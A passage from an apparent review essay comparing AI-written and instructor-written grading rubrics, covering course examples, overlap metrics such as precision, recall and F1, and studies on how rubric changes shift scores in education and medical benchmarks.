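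GPT-4's five criteria closely follow the wording of the question. The version the researchers sent to GPT-4 already reads like a list of criteria, with phrases such as "Correctly identify both detection methods". Wenger's rubric includes clear writing and the use of graph data, which are not in the question. Much of the resemblance between the two rubrics may therefore come from the question, and GPT-4 may have done little more than divide it into parts.

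The second question asks how a star's type affects the distance at which a planet could have liquid water. Students then assess claims by two fictional characters, Yousef and Lora. Wenger gives 2 points for the relationship, 3 for each claim and 2 for clarity. GPT-4 again wrote five criteria worth 2 points each, covering the relationship, each of the two claims, the use of data and clarity. Its rubric for the first question has no separate criterion for clarity, although both rubrics came from the same request. In all six published rubrics, GPT-4 divided the points equally, which suggests that it didn't weight the criteria by importance.

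GPT-4's second rubric also counts the same fault more than once. Suppose a student responds to both claims with sensible explanations but no data, and does everything else well. With Wenger's rubric, the student loses 1 point on each claim and gets 8 out of 10. With GPT-4's, the student loses 2 points for the use of data and then 1 or 2 more on each claim, because the criteria for the claims also require data. The grade is between 4 and 6, depending on how strict the grader is.

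### Partial credit

GPT-4's published rubrics list what to look for and how many points it is worth, but none describes levels of quality, so they are closer to checklists than to rubrics in IDEA's sense. Wenger's rubric for the detection methods has five levels. For example, a student who identifies and explains one method gets 2 points, and one who identifies both but explains them poorly gets 3. With GPT-4's rubric, the grader has to decide what earns 1 point out of 2, and two graders could easily decide differently.

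In history and philosophy, each of GPT-4's criteria is worth one point, and the researchers had asked for whole numbers. Read literally, the rubric gives no partial credit for an answer that shows some understanding, but GPT-4 didn't apply it that way. Its average grade was 2.95 on two of the four questions, which is impossible if all ten grades are whole numbers, and the standard deviations Golchin and colleagues report imply fractional grades on the other two. With Wenger's rubric, the figures for all four questions fit whole-number grades. GPT-4 seems to have made up half points when its rubric had no levels between 0 and 1.

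### Demands specific to the course

Some of Wenger's rubrics contain rules that someone outside the course probably wouldn't guess. One astronomy question asks how a large cloud of gas turns into a star and planets, and an answer must mention gravity, which causes the collapse, to earn all 3 points. A student who describes the cloud shrinking and flattening into a disk without mentioning gravity can get at most 2. Another question asks how astronomy differs from a laboratory science, and the rubric lists two points that a full answer should discuss: astronomers observe rather than experiment, and most of their evidence is distant or indirect.

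GPT-4's rubrics for these questions are among the missing ones, so nobody outside the project can check whether they included gravity. Its rubric for the second astrobiology question gives some idea of how it handled such details. Wenger's rubric deducts 1 point if a student doesn't define the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water. GPT-4 had the reference answer, which begins with that definition, when it wrote its rubric, but its criterion covers only the relationship between the zone and the type of star. Similarly, the reference answer to the first question names the two detection methods, but GPT-4's criterion only requires that the student "correctly identifies" them.

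GPT-4's criteria may be vague partly because it was asked for a rubric "capable of fairly evaluating any kind of student writing assignment". The vagueness did less harm in the experiment than it might elsewhere, because GPT-4 had the reference answer again when it graded. A teaching assistant given only the rubric would already need to know the right answers.

A more careful request can't give the model every convention an instructor grades by. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) notes that the conventions for grading proofs in a particular course are often implicit. If an instructor has never written a convention down, a model can't find it in the question.

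Researchers who use rubrics to judge AI systems' answers have found similar faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives one example in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked and another in which a vague criterion lets a wrong answer pass. For *C2* (2026), researchers examined 80 rubrics by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without knowing which model had written each one. Of these, 21% omitted something important and 26% included something irrelevant. The rates for GPT-4's coursework rubrics could be higher or lower, because both the model and the task are different.

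Such faults can reverse which answers pass and fail. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a user asks for a program that handles all cases, which is impossible. The human rubric gives credit for saying so. The model-written rubric lists technical features, such as the use of particular software libraries, so the honest answer fails and a misleading one passes.

### Three answers with the same average

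An invented example with the 4-point history rubrics shows how these differences can disappear in an average. The first student's answer is thorough and refers well to the course, but it contains nothing original and doesn't say which question it answers. The second student's answer is the same except that it names the question. The third student writes a clear and original answer that neither names the question nor uses any course material.

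| Answer | Wenger: question named | Wenger: argument | Wenger: total | GPT-4: understanding | GPT-4: sources | GPT-4: clarity | GPT-4: originality | GPT-4: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | | 3.0 | | | | | 3.0 |

The three answers average 3.0 under both rubrics, but two of them get different grades. Wenger's rubric ranks the second answer highest and the third lowest, while GPT-4's gives all three the same grade. The first answer's grades match only by coincidence, because under one rubric it loses its point for not naming the question and under the other for lack of originality.

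This could have happened in the real data too. Wenger scored each part of his rubric, but Impey and colleagues report only total grades, so readers can't see how often matching totals came from different deductions.

### Feedback to students

For a student who wants to improve, the reasons behind a grade matter more than the total. The first student in the example learns from Wenger's rubric to name the question next time, which takes a few words, but learns from GPT-4's to be more original. If the student follows only the second lesson and Wenger grades the next answer, the student earns nothing for the extra effort and still misses the point for naming the question.

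A rubric can also lead GPT-4 to leave out useful feedback. The early version of the paper by Golchin and colleagues includes GPT-4's comments on one answer to the first astrobiology question. With only the reference answer, GPT-4 gave 9 out of 10, taking off a point for a mistake about the graphs. The student had written that a star's radial velocity, rather than the planet's orbital period, lasted about 275 days. With Wenger's rubric, GPT-4 gave 10 and didn't mention the mistake. That rubric has a point for using data from the graphs but none for interpreting them correctly. Both times, GPT-4 also missed that the reference answer gives the period as about 200 days.

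GPT-4's rubrics have an advantage for feedback because they separate faults that Wenger's rubric combines. A history student who gets 2 out of 3 from Wenger for the argument can't tell whether the answer was unclear or lacked course material. GPT-4's rubric gives clarity and course material a point each. But separate scores help only if the grader really judges each criterion. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) studied 3,041 student answers to computer science questions and found that models' comments, suggestions and scores for each criterion looked more thorough than they were.

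The lack of levels also limits the feedback, since a student who loses a point for clarity can't look up what a clearer answer would have contained. In *Appropriate Criteria*, Brookhart (2018) reviewed research on rubrics in higher education and expected that rubrics that count elements instead of describing quality would be more useful for grading than for learning. Some of Wenger's levels have the same weakness. For example, a student loses a point for naming one wavelength region instead of two.

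### The case for GPT-4's criteria

A difference from Wenger's rubric isn't necessarily a mistake. His criterion that students name their chosen question probably helps peer graders, who need to know which of the three questions an answer addresses. But naming the question requires no knowledge of astronomy, and the researchers had already sorted the answers by question for the experiment. A rubric without this criterion arguably measures the students' understanding better.

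In astrobiology, GPT-4's criteria match the question more closely than Wenger's in two places. The question asks students to explain why the data reveal a planet's characteristics, and GPT-4 gives 2 points for this, while Wenger's criterion only requires them to identify the characteristics. Wenger's rubric also gives a point for "clearly" identifying one planet as Earth-like, which, read literally, would include a student who clearly picks the wrong planet. GPT-4's criterion requires students to identify the planet "correctly".

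Wenger's history rubric has a gap too. An answer that misses the question but cites plenty of course material fits none of the levels, because the 0-point level requires an answer to both miss the question and lack course material.

Simple criteria may also help graders agree. According to Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?*, consistency between graders falls as the number of quality levels rises. For the same reason, Wenger and his colleagues kept the scales short for subjective criteria such as clarity. Even originality is a defensible criterion for some questions. Nobody knows exactly what nomads thought about the sky, so a good answer has to speculate. Impey and colleagues admit that even an instructor would find it hard to write a concrete rubric for this course.

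Wenger's written rubric may not include all the criteria he uses to grade. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors often supplement the rubric students see with private criteria, because public rubrics tend to be too general for careful grading. If Wenger did this, a model could reproduce his rubric word for word and still miss some of his criteria.

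## Measuring how far two rubrics overlap

A careful reader can compare six pairs of rubrics but not hundreds, so in larger comparisons researchers treat one rubric, usually the human one, as the reference. They search the other rubric for a counterpart to each reference criterion and count the matches. The resulting overlap figure depends heavily on what they accept as a counterpart, so it is less exact than it looks.

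### Precision, recall and F1

Most studies report some form of these three figures:

- precision = model-written criteria with a counterpart ÷ all model-written criteria
- recall = human criteria with a counterpart ÷ all human criteria
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is low when the model adds criteria of its own, and recall is low when it leaves out some of the human's. F1 is an average that stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by writing fifty criteria to cover everything.

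For the first astrobiology question, four of GPT-4's five criteria have a counterpart in Wenger's rubric, so precision is 0.80. The one without a counterpart is explaining why the data reveal the planets' characteristics. GPT-4 covered three of Wenger's five criteria, leaving out clear writing and the use of graph data, so recall is 0.60. The F1 score is 0.69.

Some studies instead report the share of missed criteria, which is 1 − recall (here 40%), and the share of unmatched criteria, which is 1 − precision (here 20%). Redundancy is calculated from the model's rubric alone. It is the number of pairs of criteria that largely repeat each other, divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n criteria. GPT-4's five criteria for the second astrobiology question make ten pairs. The criterion for using data overlaps with each of the two criteria for the characters' claims, so redundancy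 is 2/10, or 0.20.

These formulas ignore points. GPT-4 covered three of Wenger's criteria, worth 7 of his 10 points, so recall weighted by points would be 0.70. Picking the Earth-like planet counts as a full match even though GPT-4 gave it twice as many points as Wenger did.

### The effect of the matching rule

The 0.69 figure depends on a fairly lenient rule, which counts two criteria as a match if one covers part of what the other requires. Other rules are just as reasonable.

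| Rule for a match | GPT-4's criteria matched | Wenger's criteria covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related topic | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Same requirement, or part of it | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| As above, but each criterion can match only once | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exactly the same requirement | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the loosest rule, GPT-4's criterion about explaining the data matches Wenger's point for using the data. The third rule penalizes GPT-4 for splitting Wenger's criterion for detection methods into two. Under the strictest rule, only the criterion for identifying the planets' characteristics still matches. Even the criteria for picking the Earth-like planet don't match, because one uses "clearly" and the other "correctly".

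The measured overlap between two rubrics can depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three recent models write rubrics for 105 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. F1 between the models' rubrics and the physicians' was around 0.5 when the matching model rated how similar two criteria were, but about 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

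The similarity ratings come from Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, who avoid a yes-or-no decision. A language model rates each pair of criteria from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning), and dividing by 9 gives a similarity s between 0 and 1. If the model-written criteria are g₁ to gₙ and the human ones h₁ to hₘ, then

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(gⱼ, hᵢ) and recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(gⱼ, hᵢ).

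The formula averages each criterion's similarity to its closest counterpart, and F1 is calculated as before. Dhole and Agichtein count a criterion as missed or unmatched if its best similarity falls below a cutoff. They measure redundancy by counting the pairs of criteria within the model's rubric whose similarity is above the same cutoff.

An F1 of 0.5 on this scale could mean that half of the criteria have perfect counterparts and the rest have none, or that every criterion has a counterpart that only half matches it. The ratings in Skalnes and colleagues suggest a case closer to the second. Of the criteria written by Claude Opus 5 that the graded answers met, 69% had a similarity of at least 3 to some expert criterion, 41% at least 5, 22% at least 7, and only 3% the full 9. Depending on the cutoff, a researcher could therefore report that most of the criteria match or that almost none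 do.

The matching model also makes mistakes. For *RubricBench*, experts checked 200 model-written criteria by hand and agreed with the automatic matching at a rate of 0.79. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) instead has a model score, from 0 to 10, how well one rubric as a whole covers the concerns of the other. This doesn't penalize a rubric for splitting or merging criteria, but it doesn't show which criteria are missing.

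Skalnes and colleagues also matched criteria without relying on their wording. They had a model edit an answer to meet one criterion it had failed, then checked whether the edited answer also met more criteria in the other rubric. For 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria, the edited answer met no more of the expert criteria. When they instead made the answer fail a criterion it had met, the edits for 47% to 57% of the model-written criteria had no effect on the expert rubric's results. The edits that made answers worse changed about twice as many words, which probably explains some of the difference.

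### Overlap and grading accuracy in school science

Overlap would matter most to teachers if rubrics closer to a human's also produced better grades. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, using 12 middle-school science questions, mostly about physics. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

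In one task, Shwan heats one dish of water, cools another and leaves a third at room temperature, then drops a red-coated candy into each. Students describe what happens to the particles of water and dye. The human-written analytic rubric has four rules, including that the answer must identify both kinds of particle and must be a meaningful sentence. Human graders had already rated each answer at a level such as "beginning", "developing" or "proficient". For each question, the researchers picked 100 of these answers, balanced across the levels.

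Mixtral wrote a rubric for each question under four conditions. In the first, it received the human rubric for one other question, and in the second, the human rubrics for all 11 others. The third and fourth conditions added to those 11 either the human holistic rubric for the question itself or up to five graded answers to it. Mixtral then graded the 100 answers with each of these rubrics, with the human analytic rubric, and with no analytic rubric.

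| Rubric | Rules per question | Precision | Recall | F1 | Grades correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.8% |
| Human | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.4% |
| Model, one example rubric | 3.25 | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 49.2% |
| Model, 11 example rubrics | 2.50 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 49.4% |
| Model, 11 examples and holistic rubric | 2.75 | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 54.6% |
| Model, 11 examples and graded answers | 3.33 | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 | 48.4% |

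(Each F1 is an average over the 12 questions, so it differs slightly from what the precision and recall in the same row would give.)

The best F1, 0.752, partly reflects human work. For the question about the dishes, the holistic rubric's description of a proficient answer already mentions both kinds of particle, their motion and the effect of temperature. These points cover three of the four analytic rules, so Mixtral only had to separate them. Even with this help, the improvement over 0.664 was not statistically significant.

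The drop to 0.350 was significant and surprised the researchers, since graded answers should show a language model what the graders want. Mixtral instead wrote rules about keywords. For a question on how heat changes the movement of water molecules, one of its rules was "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", where "the model" means the student's scientific model. The rule doesn't require the student to say that the molecules move faster.

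Such a rule can still predict grades because, as Wu and colleagues point out, students who mention water molecules and kinetic energy have probably explained the rest correctly too. However, once students know the rule, they can earn the credit by writing the keywords without an explanation. Comparing grades on old answers would not reveal this validity problem, because those students hadn't seen the rule.

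Some of the other mismatches are debatable. The researchers matched rules with a small language model that rates similarity from 0 to 1. Precision required a rating of at least 0.5 and recall at least 0.6, so a pair rated 0.55 counted as a match for precision but not for recall. In one case, the human rule was that air particles in a ball move faster when the ball warms up. Mixtral wrote that they move slower when it cools down, and the program counted this as wrong. The two rules describe the same physics, but Wu and colleagues note that a student who can explain the effect of cooling may not understand the effect of warming.

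Grading accuracy hardly varied with these differences. Without an analytic rubric, Mixtral got 34.8% of the grades right, about what guessing among three levels would achieve. The human rubric raised this by 15.6 percentage points, and the keyword rubrics with an F1 of 0.350 raised it by 13.6. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,200 answers. Grading accuracy is therefore a weak test of a rubric's content.

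Wu and colleagues nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and accuracy and conclude that better rubrics lead to better grading. The correlation uses only the six rows of the table. Two of the F1 values are fixed by definition, at 0 for having no rubric and 1 for the human rubric. Three of the four model-written conditions are within 1 percentage point of each other in accuracy, so their order means little. They report p < 0.01, but this comes from an approximation meant for larger samples, and counting the possible orders of six items gives 0.017. The most accurate grades also came from a model-written rubric, not the human one. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows instructions better when they are written in its own style.

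A later comparison of finance rubrics had a similar result. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), rubrics that a model wrote when asked directly covered 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4% of the expert criteria on three benchmarks. Checklists of yes-or-no questions, also written by the model, covered only 20.5%, 13.4% and 19.0%. Yet on all three benchmarks, the checklists' rankings of the answers were at least as close to the expert rubrics' rankings as the direct rubrics' rankings were.

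### Rubrics for similar questions as examples

Wu and colleagues took their example rubrics from other questions in the same set, and using 11 examples gave a higher F1 than using one. Dhole and Agichtein studied which examples help most. They tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on two samples from HealthBench and on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions with human-written rubrics.

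Their method, RubricRAG, searches a collection for the questions most similar to the new one and puts the human rubrics for those questions in the prompt, using 20 for HealthBench and five for ResearchRubrics. They compared it with a prompt that had no examples and one that had random examples. They also compared it with fine-tuning the model to reproduce human rubrics, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model partly for similarity to human criteria. The last column of the table shows how closely the scores for physicians' answers under the model-written rubrics followed their scores under the human rubrics.

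| Method | F1, HealthBench | F1, HealthBench Hard | F1, ResearchRubrics | Rank correlation of scores, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.426 |
| Random examples | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.466 |
| Similar questions, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Similar questions, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 | 0.545 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.481 | 0.436 | not tested | 0.457 |
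| Reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.506 | not tested | 0.331 |

Retrieval without a reasoning step did best in every column, but it raised F1 by only about 0.05 on HealthBench. The share of unmatched criteria improved more, from 56% to 41% at a similarity cutoff of 0.2. This measure also depends heavily on the cutoff. Without examples, 56% of the model's criteria were unmatched at 0.2, but only 9% at 0.1.

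Overlap and scores need separate checks, as the two trained models show. Fine-tuning made the wording more like the physicians' but the meaning less similar. Reinforcement learning raised F1 above the result without examples, but its rubrics had the lowest correlation of all with the physicians' scores. Apparently, rewarding a model for similarity to physicians' rubrics can reduce agreement with their scores.

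Dhole and Agichtein print the rubrics for one question, asked by a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria, many of them specific, such as advising massage of the uterus for heavy bleeding after birth. Given no examples, Qwen wrote ten criteria, mostly general ones about urgency and transfer to a better-equipped facility.

Half of those ten criteria also have the wrong sign. For example, the rubric assigns −5 points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management" without professional care, which is what the answer should do. Taken literally, the rubric gives an answer that meets all ten criteria a total of zero, with 17 points gained and 17 lost. Mistakes like this may explain why answers by physicians averaged −0.035 with the rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 with the human ones. The overlap measures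 can't detect these mistakes because the matching model receives only the text of the criteria, not their points.

Given similar questions as examples, the model wrote more specific criteria, and only one of 12 had this fault. The criteria also became more repetitive. One rewards advice to transfer to a hospital and another penalizes its absence, so an answer without that advice loses out on points twice. Over all the questions, redundancy rose from 0.126 to 0.170. Dhole and Agichtein regard this redundancy as a failure of the method, but the model may have copied it from its examples. The physicians' own rubric for the woman in labor also has several criteria about transfer. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to change one criterion at a time, they found the expert rubrics more redundant than those by any of the three models.

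Newer models have not raised these figures much. Skalnes and colleagues used the same similarity prompt and found an F1 of around 0.5 for three models much more capable than Qwen3-14B, including Claude Opus 5. The three models' scores differed by 0.04 or less. The two studies used different samples and matching models, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, either better models don't write rubrics much more like a physician's, or the measure is too crude to detect the difference.

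### Valid criteria without a counterpart

All of these measures treat the human rubric as complete. A useful criterion that the human didn't think of lowers precision as much as a useless one. Dhole and Agichtein label unmatched criteria "hallucinations". That label would cover GPT-4's criterion about explaining the data, although it comes straight from the question.

The rubric that Qwen wrote from similar questions gives credit for saying that a trained birth attendant should be present, which seems sensible. It also gives credit for recommending a birth plan, which is less useful to a woman already in labor. Neither criterion closely matches any of the physicians' criteria, so judging which one belongs in the rubric requires knowledge of the subject.

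*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind, done by hand, between 116 human-written checklist items and 158 written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The items were for tasks such as writing a recommendation letter of about 250 words. Of GPT-4o's items, 104 had a human counterpart. Many of the other 54 covered things that the task didn't mention but that mattered for judging the answer, while the items that only humans wrote were more often about format. The overlap is high partly because tasks like these state their requirements, as the first astrobiology question does.

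The objection applies mainly to low precision, since a model that adds good criteria can still leave out essential ones. Low recall is harder to dismiss, unless the human criteria the model misses are dispensable, like Wenger's point for naming the chosen question. A study can avoid the problem by judging each rubric against the task instead of against another rubric, as *C2* does when it checks for omissions and irrelevant criteria.

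### How far two human authors agree

An F1 of 1 is the wrong target if two experts' rubrics would not reach it when compared with each other. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Dhole and Agichtein had a second set of human rubrics for the same questions, so their figures have no human baseline. No published study seems to have matched two instructors' criteria one by one.

The closest measurement is in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), in which three trained graders each wrote a rubric for the same ten business school assignments. All three had the business case and the instructor's solution, but none saw an automatically generated rubric before writing their own. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same assignment differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

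A difference in length limits how far two rubrics can overlap. Two rubrics of average length that differ by the average amount would have about 9 and 12.5 criteria. If each criterion can match only once, their F1 can't exceed about 0.83, even if every criterion in the shorter rubric has a perfect counterpart. The real overlap is presumably lower, but Patel and colleagues compared only the number of criteria and the scores, not the content.

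When graders scored the same answer with their own rubrics, only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within 10 percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Between the graders and an automatic system using a model-written rubric, 40% of the scores were within 10 points. These differences reflect both the rubric and the grader, and the sample was only ten assignments. When the graders saw the model-written rubrics next to their own, they judged 96% of them to be either strongly aligned or "divergent but valid". The published figure doesn't separate these two categories, and the second is the one that matters for the objection.

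Reviews of scientific papers offer a larger comparison, though only by analogy, because a reviewer's comments are not a rubric. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) counted how many of GPT-4's comments on a paper matched a comment by a human reviewer, and did the same for pairs of human reviewers. Because longer lists produce more matches, it also cut the first human's list to the number of comments GPT-4 had made. GPT-4 overlapped with a human about as much as two humans overlapped with each other, so an overlap well below 100% does not mean GPT-4 did worse than a second human reviewer. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) puts GPT-4's overlap at 31% to 34% for papers in the Nature family of journals and about 42% for papers at a machine learning conference.

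The overlap also depends on which person writes the reference rubric. In interviews for *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), ten experts and ten laypeople wrote criteria for judging AI-written advice on nutrition and mathematics teaching. Dietitians set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar, while people who had been to a dietitian cared more about cost, plain language and layout. The researchers collected criteria both before and after participants saw the AI's answers, because people tend to revise their criteria as they grade. Two rubrics written by the same person at different times may therefore differ as well.

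A model's rubrics also vary from one attempt to the next. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three rubrics for each of a set of programming tasks. Their length and broad distribution of weight hardly changed, but the individual criteria changed enough to affect the scores. An overlap figure based on one rubric per question, like the 0.69 for the first astrobiology question, could therefore differ on another attempt. Judging whether 0.69 is low would also require another astronomer's rubric for that question, which nobody has written. If its overlap with Wenger's were 0.90, GPT-4's result would be poor, but if it were 0.65, GPT-4 would have done as well as a colleague.

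## How a change of rubric changes the scores

Mixtral's grading accuracy with Wu and colleagues' keyword rubrics showed that two rubrics can share few criteria and still produce similar grades. To measure how a rubric affects grades, researchers have to give the same grader the same answers and change only the rubric.

If every criterion is either met or not met and there are no penalties, the average score on a question is

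average = 100 × Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k and pₖ is the share of answers that meet it. A rubric writer can therefore raise the average by making criteria easier to meet or by moving points to the easy ones. A longer rubric isn't necessarily harder. An extra criterion lowers the average only if the share of answers that meet it is below the current average.

### Rubrics by cancer doctors and by GPT-5

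In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a nonprofit. GPT-5 graded answers from 22 AI systems, once with rubrics written by oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) and once with rubrics it had written. Its grading prompt contained the question, the answer and the rubric, but no reference answer.

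AI models helped produce the fellows' rubrics. For each question, two fellows wrote separate rubrics after seeing sample answers from four AI models. The guidelines asked for yes-or-no criteria in full sentences, each worth up to 10 points, with penalties of up to 10 points for misleading content. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the sample answers with each rubric, and where their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, GPT-4.1 reworded the rubric. Next, an AI model merged the two rubrics for each question, combining criteria with the same meaning and keeping those that only one fellow had written. It was told not to add medical content or change any points. A third fellow then decided which criteria to keep and how many points to give them. This produced 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question.

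The rewording could change how hard a criterion was to meet. One fellow's criterion, worth 10 points, was that high-dose vitamin C "has not been proven to improve outcomes" in cancer. One AI grader gave an answer 0 because it didn't mention this, and the other gave it 10 because it didn't recommend vitamin C. In the new version, the answer "should explicitly state" that the benefit is unproven. The two graders can now agree, but an answer that only avoids recommending vitamin C loses the 10 points.

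Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines as the fellows, along with sample answers from four models. (They say the fellows had the same samples, but the paper's two lists name different versions of Llama and Olmo.) The 22 systems scored 17.9 points higher on average with GPT-5's rubrics than with the fellows', but 18 of them moved by at most one place in the ranking.

The increase can't have been the same for every system. With the fellows' rubrics, scores ranged from 46.5% to 82.3%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. With GPT-5's rubrics, Grok-4 scored highest, rising 14.8 points from 80.4% to 95.2%, while o3 can have gained at most 12.9 points. Both gained less than the average, so some weaker systems must have gained more.

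GPT-5 was a reasonable choice of grader. On a sample of 40 questions, its kappa with the fellows averaged 0.53, and the kappa between two fellows was 0.52. But this check used the human rubrics, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 applied its own rubrics.

### Where the extra points can come from

A single criterion can make a large difference to the score in the fellows' rubric for a question about vitamin C infusions, which has 12 criteria worth 44 points in total. A response earns 10 points for recommending a talk with an oncologist, which most chatbots probably do without being asked. Earning another 10 takes specific knowledge, because the response must state that a particular set of US treatment guidelines doesn't recommend vitamin C.

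Suppose an answer mentions recent trials without identifying them (5 points), explains how the treatment might work (3), mentions side effects and drug interactions (1 each) and recommends talking to an oncologist (10). It earns 20 out of 44 points, or 45%. If the rubric left out the 10-point criterion about the guidelines, the same answer would get 20 out of 34, or 59%. If the rubric instead gave those 10 points for saying that the evidence is limited, and the answer said so, it would get 30 out of 44, or 68%.

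Penalties also matter, because they lower the score without changing the maximum. Another of the fellows' rubrics, on how to confirm that cancer has spread to the liver, has criteria worth 45 points and takes off 5 if the answer claims that scans alone can prove it. An answer that earns 40 points on the criteria but makes this claim gets 78% instead of 89%.

GPT-5's criteria may have been easier to meet because they were more general, like those that Qwen wrote for the woman in labor. GPT-5 may also have listed the same points as the systems it was grading, since language models are trained on much the same text. If so, its rubrics would raise students' scores less than AI systems' scores. The published comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

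The difference may also come from how the fellows' rubrics were made. Merging two doctors' lists, including items that only one of them had thought of, tends to produce a broad rubric that few answers can satisfy. Zhao and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low scores partly to short answers that didn't cover everything the fellows wanted. GPT-5's rubrics did not go through this process, so the 17.9-point difference is between a single author's rubrics and the combined work of three doctors. A single fellow's first draft might also have given higher scores than the final version.

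### Same order, more passes

Five students have scores of 48, 55, 61, 70 and 78, and the pass mark is 60. If a new rubric adds 18 points to every score, the order stays the same, but all five students pass instead of three.

A real rubric would probably change some scores more than others. The last column of the table assumes that the new rubric keeps the old criteria but gives 48% of its points for things all five students did, such as answering in full sentences. Each new score is then 48 plus 0.52 times the old one.

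| Student | Old rubric | 18 points added | Easy criteria added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 66 | 73 |
| B | 55 | 73 | 77 |
| C | 61 | 79 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 88 | 84 |
| E | 78 | 96 | 89 |
| Average | 62.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Passes | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The students' ranking stays the same in both cases because points that every student earns don't affect the difference between two students' scores. The ranking can change only if the new rubric includes criteria that only some students meet and these favor different students than the old criteria did.

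Easy criteria make the ranking less reliable. They shrink the gap between B and C from 6 points to about 3, but the effect of the grader's mistakes shrinks in the same proportion only if it makes no new ones on the easy criteria. Rounding to the nearest 5 points would give B a 75 and C an 80, but C and D would be only 5 points apart instead of 10. Scores near the top of the scale, such as Grok-4's 95.2%, also leave little room to distinguish a good system from a better one.

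Averaging over many questions helps keep the ranking of systems the same when the rubric changes. In *PanCanBench*, an odd criterion in one rubric affects only one question out of 282, and the effects of odd criteria in different rubrics can cancel out. Results for single answers are less stable. When Zhao and colleagues had an AI judge compare pairs of answers without a rubric, it agreed with the rubric scores on only 38% to 59% of the questions, depending on which two systems' answers it compared. A student's grade on one essay is more like one of these comparisons than like an average over 282 questions.

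The order is enough for a hospital choosing the best of several chatbots, or a teacher awarding a single prize. It isn't enough for a pass mark, a degree classification, or a rule that a medical chatbot must score at least 90%, or for comparing this year's class with last year's if the rubric has changed in between. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, for their own benchmark, AI-written rubrics can't replace the human ones but could be used to rank systems.

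Even a ranking can go wrong if students answer different questions, as they did in the Arizona history course. If a new rubric raised scores on one question by 18 points but left the others unchanged, students who had picked that question would overtake better students who hadn't.

A teacher can correct for a uniform shift by grading a sample of answers with both rubrics and moving the pass mark. With the easy criteria in the table, a pass mark of about 79 would fail A and B again. Moving the pass mark doesn't work if the new rubric also changes the order of the scores.

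### When the grader also has a reference answer

In the Arizona courses, the grades GPT-4 gave averaged only about 1 point out of 100 higher with its own rubrics than with the instructor's. One likely reason for the contrast with *PanCanBench* is that every prompt included the reference answer, which made up for vague criteria.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It turns a tabletop detective game into a reasoning test in which people and AI models answer questions such as how a victim died. The test needed an automatic grader, so five people independently graded a set of sample answers from 0 to 3, and GPT-4.1 graded the same answers with five different prompts, called modes. Each mode included the question and a reference answer.

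- Mode 1 had a general scale, on which 0 means that no elements of the answer are correct, 1 some, 2 most and 3 all. It also had the full solution of the case and examples of answers that people had already graded.
- Mode 2 had the same parts in a different order.
- Mode 3 was Mode 1 without the case solution.
- Mode 4 replaced the general scale with a rubric that GPT-4.1 had written for that question from the reference answer, the graded examples and the case solution.
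- Mode 5 was the same as Mode 4, except that GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric without the case solution.

GPT-4.1's rubrics defined the four scores specifically for each question, gave two or three examples of each score, and explained how to handle unclear cases such as misspelled names.

| Comparison | Same score | Root mean square difference |
|---|---|---|
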